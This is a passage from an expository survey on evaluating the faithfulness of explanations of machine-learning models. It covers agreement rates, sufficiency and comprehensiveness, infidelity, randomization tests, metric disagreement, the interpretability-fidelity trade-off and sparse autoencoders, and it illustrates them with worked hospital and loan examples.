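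These results complicate Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. Olah's transcoder gives nearly the right numbers at the end of the layer, so it would pass a comparison made only there. Whether an explanation matches the model's internal steps depends on how finely the researcher divides the computation. Finer steps let fewer wrong explanations pass, and Olah suspects that two sorting programs whose memory matched after every operation would have to be the same program.

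### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can look up a network's reasoning, so researchers test explanations for properties they think a faithful one should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests. They don't endorse the assumptions, and each has counterexamples.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It supports two tests of fidelity. A method fails the first if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. An explanation fails the second if following it produces different outputs from the model's, as the three rules do for 130 patients.

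The sorting programs are a counterexample, and Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption on similar grounds, citing work by Anders and colleagues on models that behave alike but work very differently inside. However, the counterexample undermines only the first test. A surrogate that gives a different output from the model must still be wrong about something, because identical reasoning guarantees identical outputs. But Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to mimic another model's predictions while producing different attention heatmaps (which show how much weight the model gives each word). The mismatch did not by itself prove the heatmaps unfaithful, because the mimics may have reached those predictions through different reasoning.

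According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Lago and colleagues ran a similar check on synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

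Suppose, though, that the hospital discards its network and uses the three rules themselves in a program that stops at the first rule that applies. Two patients each take eleven medicines and live alone, but one has had three admissions and the other has had two. The program rates the first as high-risk because of her admissions and never reaches the second rule. It rates the other as high-risk because of his medicines and living alone. The cases are almost the same and get the same rating, but their true explanations have nothing in common. A method that gave both patients the same reason would be clearer but less sound. Dembinsky and colleagues and Lago and colleagues both list stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, as a separate property from fidelity, and this example supports that distinction.

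The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps and attributions depend on it, and so do tests that delete the supposedly important parts and check whether the output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues note that such tests can mislead when the input contains redundant information. Suppose a network rates a patient as high-risk if the record contains either a diagnosis of heart failure ($x_1 = 1$) or a prescription for a heart-failure drug ($x_2 = 1$):

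$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

If a patient has both the diagnosis and the prescription, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, but deleting both changes it to 0. An analyst who deletes only one item at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Separate scores for the two items cannot fully describe this rule, in which either item is enough for an output of 1.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests that rest on different assumptions may capture different aspects of it and can give different results. A failed test is still informative if its assumption holds for the model being explained. For example, an analyst can check whether the network's inputs overlap before relying on a deletion test.

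### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used such tests to prove one method after another unfaithful by finding a case where it failed. They call this unproductive, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. If a model can reason in more ways than there are possible explanations, some of those ways must share an explanation, which will be wrong for some inputs. The hospital's rules contain only a few reasons, while the network combines 40 facts in a great many ways, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one.

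The argument does not cover every short description. "Absolute value" describes Olah's original layer in two words and loses nothing, because it is another way of writing the same function. But large networks seldom seem to have descriptions that are both short and exact. For these networks, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is rather than whether it is faithful.

They suggest that researchers could grade a method's fidelity by model and task, and might find it faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by region of the input, down to single cases. Suppose that 650 of the hospital's 1,000 past patients were over 65, and that the rules match the network for 640 of them but for only 230 of the 350 younger patients. The overall match is still 87%, but it is more than 98% for the older patients and about two-thirds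 for the younger ones. A doctor who knows this can use the rules on the geriatric ward and ignore them for younger patients.

Nobody has a general threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold, and Lago and colleagues leave it to be set and justified for each application. Oh and Jin borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "true enough", which holds that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the argument or theory that uses it. For example, physicists can treat a planet as a point when they calculate its orbit, but not when they explain its tides.

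On that view, the percentage of matching outputs matters, but so does which claims people will rely on. If the doctors only need to know whom the network will flag, 98% may be enough. If the hospital wants to know whether postcode affects the score, rules that leave out postcode could match the network for 99 patients in 100 and still not help. A single sound statement about postcode would be enough.

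## Measuring fidelity, and why the measures disagree

The hospital's three rules agreed with the network on 87% of past patients. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 publications that measure a surrogate's fidelity by this kind of agreement. The percentage is simple to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret it.

### When high agreement means little

Suppose a bank's model refuses 10% of loan applications. The rule "never refuse" agrees with the model on 90% of them but identifies none of the applicants the model refuses. Overall agreement is misleading in this way whenever one output is much more common than the other.

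The hospital's 87% may hide the same problem. If the network rates 150 of the 1,000 past patients as high-risk, the rule "nobody is high-risk" matches it for 850, only 20 fewer than the three rules. Counting the two groups separately shows the difference. If the three rules flag 100 of the network's 150 high-risk patients and wrongly flag 80 others, they match the network for 67% of its high-risk patients and 91% of its low-risk ones, while "nobody is high-risk" matches it for 0% and 100%. Dembinsky and colleagues report that Moradi and Samwald counted each class separately for unbalanced data. *DeforestVis* (2023), which explains models with very small decision trees, relies on overall agreement but warns that it may fall short when classes are unbalanced or when some errors matter more than others.

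A surrogate can also match the original model better for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared surrogates' fidelity across groups and found accuracy gaps of up to 13.5%. Some gaps remained even when the original model was trained on equal numbers of people from each group.

In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) report that studies of surrogates mainly measure how much predictive performance the surrogate loses compared with the original model. This is a weaker test than counting the cases where the two models agree, because two models that are each right about 85% of patients may agree on only 70% if they are wrong about different people.

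A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions case by case and still miss the part of the model that someone wants explained. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict a number. Some surrogates followed the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such a surrogate would not help someone asking why the network beats the linear model.

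### Removing features

Researchers test the fidelity of a rationale or an attribution by changing the input and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. They do this because these explanations have no output of their own to compare with the model's.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built from seven text collections, defines two measures for rationales. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer on the full input $x$, $x^{R}$ the input with only the rationale $R$ left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale taken out.

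$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A rationale does well if its sufficiency value is low, meaning that the rationale alone nearly preserves the model's score, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning that the model's score drops when the rationale is removed.

These two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model's score starts at 0.1, gains 0.4 if feature Y or feature Z is present, and gains 0.4 more if X is also present. With all three features present the score is 0.9. Here is how the rationales "X" and "Y" compare:

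| Rationale | Score on the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both results are correct. Y is the better rationale by sufficiency because it raises the score on its own, which X does not. X is the better one by comprehensiveness because the score falls when X is removed but not when Y is, since Z has the same effect as Y.

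The size of a rationale also affects its scores. The rationale "X, Y and Z" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the best possible values, because it leaves nothing out. *DANCE* (2020) makes the same point about heatmaps. If a score depends on how well the model does with the highlighted features, a heatmap that marks everything as important gets the best score. Researchers therefore have to compare explanations of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues turned attributions into rationales by taking the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then averaged the results.

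Their own results include a reversal like the one in the X, Y and Z example. They explained the same text classifiers with attention weights and with gradients, which show how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness for all seven collections, but attention weights did better on sufficiency for five of them. Many of the differences were small, around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one collection, made up of sentence pairs that support or contradict each other, attention weights scored better than randomly chosen words on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

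### Predicting how much the output will change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed to test whether an attribution's scores predict changes in the output. They called their measure *infidelity*:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores and $I$ is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in the output that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. The measure squares the difference and averages it over many changes, so lower is better. When features are either present or absent, the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores.

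The result depends on which changes the tester makes. For the case with X, Y and Z all present, one attribution gives X a score of 0.4 and Y and Z scores of 0. Another uses the Shapley values, about 0.27 for each feature.

| Attribution scores for X, Y, Z | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.053 | 0 |

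Removing X alone lowers the score by 0.4, and removing Y or Z alone doesn't change it, so the first attribution exactly matches the effects of single removals. But removing all three lowers the score by 0.8, and only the Shapley values add up to that.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Gradients have the lowest possible infidelity when the changes are extremely small. Scores from removing one feature at a time have the lowest infidelity when the test also removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values have the lowest for a particular weighting of all groups of features. The researcher's choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

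### Inputs the model has never seen

All these measures require removing something from the input, but most models can't accept an input with a feature missing. The hospital's network needs 40 numbers. If the analyst removes a patient's age by setting it to zero, the record describes a newborn with heart failure who takes eleven medicines and lives alone. The network's training data contained nothing like that, so its output for this record may reveal little about how it handles real patients' records. Cutting a word out of a film review causes the same problem for a classifier trained on whole reviews.

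The tester could use an average value instead, but that may not remove the information. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that setting all the pixels along an edge to the average colour leaves the edge visible with a different contrast. Random colours remove the edge more thoroughly but may make the image less like those the network learned from. Tomsett and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which replacement will avoid this.

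Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a method called RemOve And Retrain. The tester removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training image, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the explanation method found the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. The altered images are not unusual inputs for the new network, because it was trained on them.

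Retraining takes a lot of computation because a network must be trained again for each amount removed. The test also evaluates only the explanation method as a whole, not the explanation of a single prediction, which is what a doctor or patient would receive. It measures what a new network can learn rather than what the original one used. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network relied on only one of them. A correct explanation would name that feature, but when that feature is removed, the new network could learn from the other and lose no accuracy.

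### Randomization and planted answers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations by changing the model and keeping the input the same. For example, a gradient explanation of the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is just the pair of weights, so it has to change when they change. For a neural network, the tester replaces the learned weights with random ones, in the whole network or one layer at a time, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. If the heatmaps look the same, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

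In a related test, researchers train a second network on the same data with shuffled labels, and its heatmaps should also look different from the first network's. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters. Both methods had done well on other measures.

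Passing a randomization test proves fairly little, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing is more informative, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that failure depends partly on the images. The study used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network might have to name the digit, and another the shape next to it. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those for a random network.

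Those pictures are examples of *planted ground truth*, where researchers build the task or the model themselves and so know what the explanation should be. This seems the most direct test of fidelity, but its results may not carry over to real models. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues could obtain known answers only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they later saw with more complex ones.

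### How large the disagreement is

Different explanation methods often give different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. For a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk score from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low with the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words.

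In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

A good measure of fidelity would settle such conflicts, but the measures conflict as well. Tomsett and colleagues tested several on one image classifier, using four explanation methods and 10,000 small images. One measure is how quickly the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that a method rates most relevant are removed first. Another is how slowly it falls when the least relevant pixels are removed first. A method called gradient-times-input ranked best on the first measure, when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and worst on the second. A third measure, the correlation between each pixel's relevance score and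 the effect of removing that pixel, had little correlation with the first, ranging from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the explanation method.

They also asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used a statistic that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48. They caution that results from one small classifier show only that such measures can behave this way, not that they always do.

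Later work found similar conflicts elsewhere. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, report that current measures disagree on tabular data, which leaves users unsure how to choose an explanation. For explanations written by language models, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) finds that two measures gave opposite results on about 48% of cases in one set of questions. Researchers also measure the fidelity of circuits, the parts of a language model that they believe perform a particular task. The online post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* finds that a circuit's score depends heavily on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model.

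For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what their explanations were meant to achieve. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

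### What the explanation claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of this conflict to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. They describe a fidelity test as having three parts:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original.
- The *assessment* determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
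- The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

In symbols, the fidelity of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the results. Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, the input without the rationale, and assesses it by the drop in the score. Infidelity uses many comparisons, assesses each by the squared error of the attribution's prediction, and takes the average.

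Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The eight fall into three families, and each family tests a different claim:

| Family | What the explanation is taken to claim | Example | Result for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity | Depends on which features the tester removes together |
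| Dependence | The output changes when these features do | Comprehensiveness | X is better than Y |
| Retained support and invariance | These features support the output, or the others do not affect it | Sufficiency | Y is better than X |

They argue that an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and that a rationale or attribution does not state one. If the hospital's software highlights "lives alone", one doctor might conclude that the risk would be lower if the patient lived with someone, while another might conclude that living alone is enough to make any patient high-risk. The network's behavior could support one conclusion and not the other. On this view, "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which alternatives the claim covers and how strictly it has to hold. How the explanation will be used can settle some of these choices,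 and Shanklin and colleagues try this out on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

### Are some measures simply worse instruments?

A sceptic could reply that fidelity is a single property and that some measures are bad at detecting it. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures, including infidelity, on a transparent model for which they knew the correct explanations. They concluded that such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" (quoted by Shanklin and colleagues).

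Shanklin and colleagues answer that the measures define different quantities, so they would conflict even if computed perfectly. The X, Y and Z example supports this. Its rule is fully known, the calculation has no noise, and the rule gives a score for every combination of features, so no input falls outside the model's domain. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still rank X and Y in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar four-feature case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first.

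But this doesn't account for everything that Tomsett and colleagues found. When they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the ranking of the methods changed, though both replacements were meant only to remove a pixel's information and don't seem to test different claims. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, an edge detector, which outlines shapes without consulting the classifier, was among the best scorers. In that experiment, the measure was a poor test of fidelity. Their explanation is that an edge detector gives low relevance scores to large patches of plain colour, and replacing such a patch with the average colour removes little information, whatever the classifier relies on.

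The methods' rankings change from picture to picture, perhaps because the measures are noisy, or perhaps because one method really is more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of trucks. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its next explanation will be accurate.

The choice of replacement can also change the question being asked. If the analyst replaces a patient's eleven medicines with the average number, the question is why the network rates her as riskier than a typical patient. If the analyst replaces them with zero, the question is why it rates her as riskier than someone who takes no medicines. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices of this kind could be classified either as changing the question or as leaving it the same.

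Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show how to tell whether a measure is flawed or is measuring something else. They first require that, when an explanation uses only a few features, the model should give the same output for other cases that fit the explanation. The *relevance error* is the share of those cases that get a different output. For example, if the explanation for an approved loan is "high income and low debt", the relevance error is the share of applicants with high income and low debt whom the model would refuse.

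Relevance error is extremely hard to minimize for a neural network, so Koriche and colleagues minimize an easier quantity, *fidelity error*, which is the average squared gap between a linear explanation and the model on sampled cases. They prove that, for an explanation with at most $k$ features that exactly reproduces the model's output on the case in question,

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^{k} \times \text{fidelity error}$$

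where a larger $\sigma$ means that the sampled cases lie closer to that case. With five features, the multiplier is 32 when $\sigma = 0$ and about 1.3 when $\sigma = 3$, so the easy quantity is a good guide only close to the case. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently did worse on relevance. Koriche and colleagues attribute its apparent advantage to the fact that LIME does not have to match the model's output on the very case it explains. They can call fidelity error the worse instrument because they had already said what they wanted to measure.

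Planted ground truth also depends on a prior choice about what an explanation should claim. In the pictures with one deciding object, the network needs only that object, so dependence and sufficiency give the same answer. In the X, Y and Z example, anyone can read the full rule, but it does not determine whether X or Y is the better rationale. A measure can fail a test with known answers because it is inaccurate, or because the researchers who planted the answers had a different claim in mind.

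The framework of Shanklin and colleagues covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It therefore excludes measures that retrain the model, as they acknowledge, and also those that randomize its weights or compare internal steps. Their finding that all eight measures share one standard of accuracy follows partly from this restriction. An engineer who wants to know which steps a network carries out, like someone choosing between the two sorting programs, may disagree with them about what fidelity is, not only about how to specify it.

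Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several measures, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that they should report where the measures disagree. Averaging the measures would lose that information. If an analyst subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single score, X and Y both get −0.4, even though the model's score falls without X but not without Y. Someone deciding whether to drop a feature would need to know about that difference.

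## Whether an explanation can have both properties in full

The hospital's list of 4,201 numbers describes the network exactly, but nobody can read it. The three rules are readable, but they are wrong about the network for 130 patients in 1,000. Gilpin and colleagues think explanations usually follow this pattern, with the most accurate ones hard for people to interpret and the easiest ones to interpret often inadequate for predicting what the model will do.

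A bad explanation can be both long and wrong, so the trade-off can only concern the best explanation of each length. Take a fixed model $f$ and one form of explanation, such as lists of rules. Let $F(k)$ be the highest agreement with the model that any list of at most $k$ rules can reach:

$$F(k) = \max_{g \,\text{with at most}\, k \,\text{rules}} \Pr[g(x) = f(x)]$$

A list of at most six rules is also a list of at most 20, so $F(k)$ cannot fall as $k$ grows. The claim is that, for a complex model, $F(k)$ stays below 1 for every $k$ small enough for a person to read the list. If another list of three rules matches the network for 90% of patients instead of 87%, the analyst can switch to it without making the explanation harder to read. The analyst has to trade readability for fidelity only when no other list of that length matches the network better.

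An explanation of a complex model cannot be short, sound and complete all at once. It can be short because it leaves things out, as a counterfactual about one patient does, or because it distorts them, as the three rules do. A short explanation can therefore be fully sound as long as it claims very little.

Whether an explanation can be both fully interpretable and fully faithful also depends on its form. If the risk predicted by the network rises steadily with age, a linear model can express this with one weight, while a list of rules needs a separate threshold for every step.

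### Judging a method along the whole curve

Gilpin and colleagues propose that researchers should not judge an explanation method at a single point. They should look at how it behaves all the way from its most interpretable explanation to its most complete one, and users should be able to ask for more detail at the price of more reading. Suppose the analyst fits the best lists of two, six and 20 rules to the network, which rates 150 of the 1,000 past patients as high-risk. All the numbers here are invented:

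| Rules | Rules agree with the network | High-risk patients the rules catch | Doctors apply the rules correctly | Doctors predict the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 80 of 150 | 99% | 85% |
| 6 | 92% | 115 of 150 | 96% | 89% |
| 20 | 97% | 138 of 150 | 80% | 78% |

The bottom row alone would make the method look excellent, but in the top row it does only slightly better than "nobody is high-risk", which scores 85%. A rival method might do better with two rules and worse with 20, so comparing methods at only one length could pick the wrong one for a reader who needs a different length.

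The last column combines the rules' mistakes with the doctors'. If the rules agree with the network with probability $a$ and, independently, a doctor applies them correctly with probability $p$, the doctor predicts the network's output with probability $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$, because two mistakes cancel out when there are only two possible answers. In this example, the 20 rules agree with the network most often, but doctors using them predict its output least accurately.

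Real methods also provide such curves. LIME's explanations are small models, so a researcher can count their non-zero weights and measure how well they match the original model, which Gilpin and colleagues consider an advantage. They also describe DeepRED, which is at the high-fidelity end of the curve. It turns a deep network into decision trees that match the network closely but can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

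How much fidelity a short explanation loses depends on the model. Koriche and colleagues used linear models of at most five features to explain neural networks trained on 16 public data sets. They also fitted linear models under a looser rule, which limited the total size of the weights but not their number. For a network with 37 yes/no inputs about heart disease, the average squared error was 0.162 with five features and 0.121 under the looser rule. For a network with 149 inputs, the errors were 0.224 and 0.124. For a network that predicts medical charges from 12 inputs, both errors were 0.001, so limiting the explanation to five features barely reduced its fidelity.

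### Smoother heatmaps and smoother networks

A gradient heatmap colours each pixel by how fast the output changes when that pixel changes. For networks built from ReLU units, these heatmaps tend to look like grainy noise. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, write many such methods in one form:

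$$e(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim \mathcal{N}(x)}\big[\nabla f(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly altered copy of the image $x$. When the alteration is SmoothGrad's noise, averaging the network's gradients over these copies gives the gradient of its averaged output. The heatmap therefore exactly describes a blurred version of the network, but only approximately describes the network itself.

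Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a heatmap's complexity by its *expected frequency*, which is high when scores jump about from one pixel to the next. They estimate the loss of fidelity by how far a method moves that number away from the raw gradient's. They then trained a second network in which a smooth curve, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, replaced the sharp corner of ReLU. The curve approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and they used $\beta = 0.9$. Lower is better throughout:

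| Heatmap method | ReLU network: complexity | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network: complexity | Smooth network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |

The trade-off is clear for the ReLU network, where each of the three simpler heatmaps has a gap of about 0.1. But the smooth network's raw gradient is simpler than all three and has no gap. Changing the network helped more than any choice of heatmap method for the ReLU network.

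The gap is a rough measure, because two heatmaps can be equally grainy but highlight different things. Guided backpropagation scores a perfect 0.000 on the smooth network, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps did not depend on a network's learned weights. The experiment also does not show how much accuracy a network loses by being smooth, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy. They did this to keep the comparison fair, since smooth networks usually train more slowly.

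### Short, true and uninformative

If a doctor asks why the network gave a patient a risk of 0.62 and the software answers "0.62", the answer is short and entirely faithful, but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of answer to motivate the minimum requirement that an explanation should reveal something about the model that the prediction alone does not.

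Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the reader thinks possible, for example all decision trees. The reader first sees the prediction $f(x_0)$ for one case and then an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$. The models that remain possible after each step are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

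The explanation is *informative* if it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. This is a very low bar. Even so, Günther and colleagues prove that common methods fail it when the model may be arbitrarily complex:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
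| Shapley values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that usually guarantees the output | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

The gradient case shows why. The function $f(x) = x$ has a slope of 1 everywhere. The function $g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never more than 0.01 away from $f$, but its slope at $x = 0$ is 11. That slope reflects a tiny wiggle, so a reader who learns it can infer nothing certain about any other case. The proof for decision trees is similar. A deep enough tree can put each case in a finite sample in its own tiny leaf, so it can give any predictions on that sample and still produce the required Shapley values for the patient in question. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not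 help.

Two kinds of explanation do better because they describe the output across a whole region instead of at a single point. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different output, every closer case must have the original output. If a rule is guaranteed to have no exceptions, the reader knows the output for everyone who fits it. But in practice, the software used to find counterfactuals doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

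These results are narrower than they may sound. The proofs concern what a reader can conclude with certainty, and a real trained network may be much better behaved than the worst function in its class. Günther and colleagues cover only tabular data and leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability. They also accept that such explanations can give useful hints to someone exploring data or fixing code.

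One remedy is to add a fact about how complex the model is. Suppose the software reports that the patient's risk rises by 0.1 per past admission, and also guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.02 per admission. If the network treats admissions as a continuous quantity, then for a patient who differs only by $r$ admissions, the risk differs by $0.1r$, give or take at most $0.02r^2/2$. One admission fewer lowers the risk by between 0.09 and 0.11, and three fewer lower it by between 0.21 and 0.39. The extra number lets the explanation support conclusions about other patients, but it may be hard to establish for a large network.

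### Right on average, wrong where it is used

A person who reads "high-risk because of heart failure, three admissions and living alone" will probably apply it to other patients who fit that description. An explanation can be accurate on average and still fail for exactly those patients. Koriche and colleagues split the average error of a linear explanation into two parts:

$$\text{fidelity error} = \Pr[A] \times \text{relevance error} + \Pr[\text{not } A] \times \text{error elsewhere}$$

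Here $A$ is the set of cases that the explanation treats the same way as the one being explained. If the explanation uses five yes/no features and the analyst samples all combinations equally, $A$ may contain only one case in 32. Suppose the explanation is perfect everywhere else, but the model gives 64% of the cases in $A$ the opposite extreme output. The relevance error is then 0.64, but the fidelity error is only 0.64/32, or 0.02, so an analyst who checks only the average error could accept an explanation that is wrong for nearly two-thirds of the cases that fit it.

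Sampling close to the case reduces the danger because more of the sample falls in $A$. With tight sampling ($\sigma = 3$ in the bound described earlier), the same fidelity error of 0.02 limits the relevance error to about 0.025. Conversely, an explanation can be right about everyone in $A$ but score poorly on average because it does badly elsewhere.

A guarantee for every case in $A$ usually takes more conditions than people can handle. Koriche and colleagues put the human limit at four or five interacting facts, but in their example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, covering the applicant's account, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and job. Using only the income and debt conditions leaves a 2% chance that an applicant who meets them is refused. Koriche and colleagues also prove that finding the best short explanation of a neural network is computationally very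 hard (NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP). A short explanation with almost no error may therefore exist even if no one can find it, and an apparently poor trade-off may only reflect the limits of the search.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same trade-off. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and single numbers in the list seldom match single ideas. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that switch it on. In a common version, training minimizes

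$$\Big\| x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation, and the second penalizes switching features on. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of features and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose an activation is made up of three perpendicular features with strengths 3, 2 and 1, so its squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the autoencoder can recover all three strengths exactly. With $\lambda = 2$, the strengths that minimize its loss are 2, 1 and 0. The penalty removes the weakest feature and makes the other two look weaker than they are, giving a squared error of 3, or 21% of the squared length.

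The size of the error also doesn't measure how much it matters. If an analyst kept the two strongest features at their true strengths, the error would be only 1/14, or about 7%. But the next layer might respond mainly to the feature the analyst dropped. Researchers can check this by putting the reconstruction back into the language model and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse.

Even a good reconstruction of a model's activations may not show how the model works. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a sparse feature can help reconstruct an activation without causing anything the model does. Olah's transcoder failed in a related way, when the pressure to use few units led it to memorize a data point that the original model had not memorized.

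### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The discussion so far has taken the complex model for granted. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not do this for high-stakes decisions. She called for them to stop using post-hoc explanations of black boxes, which can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues), and for developers to build intrinsically interpretable models instead.

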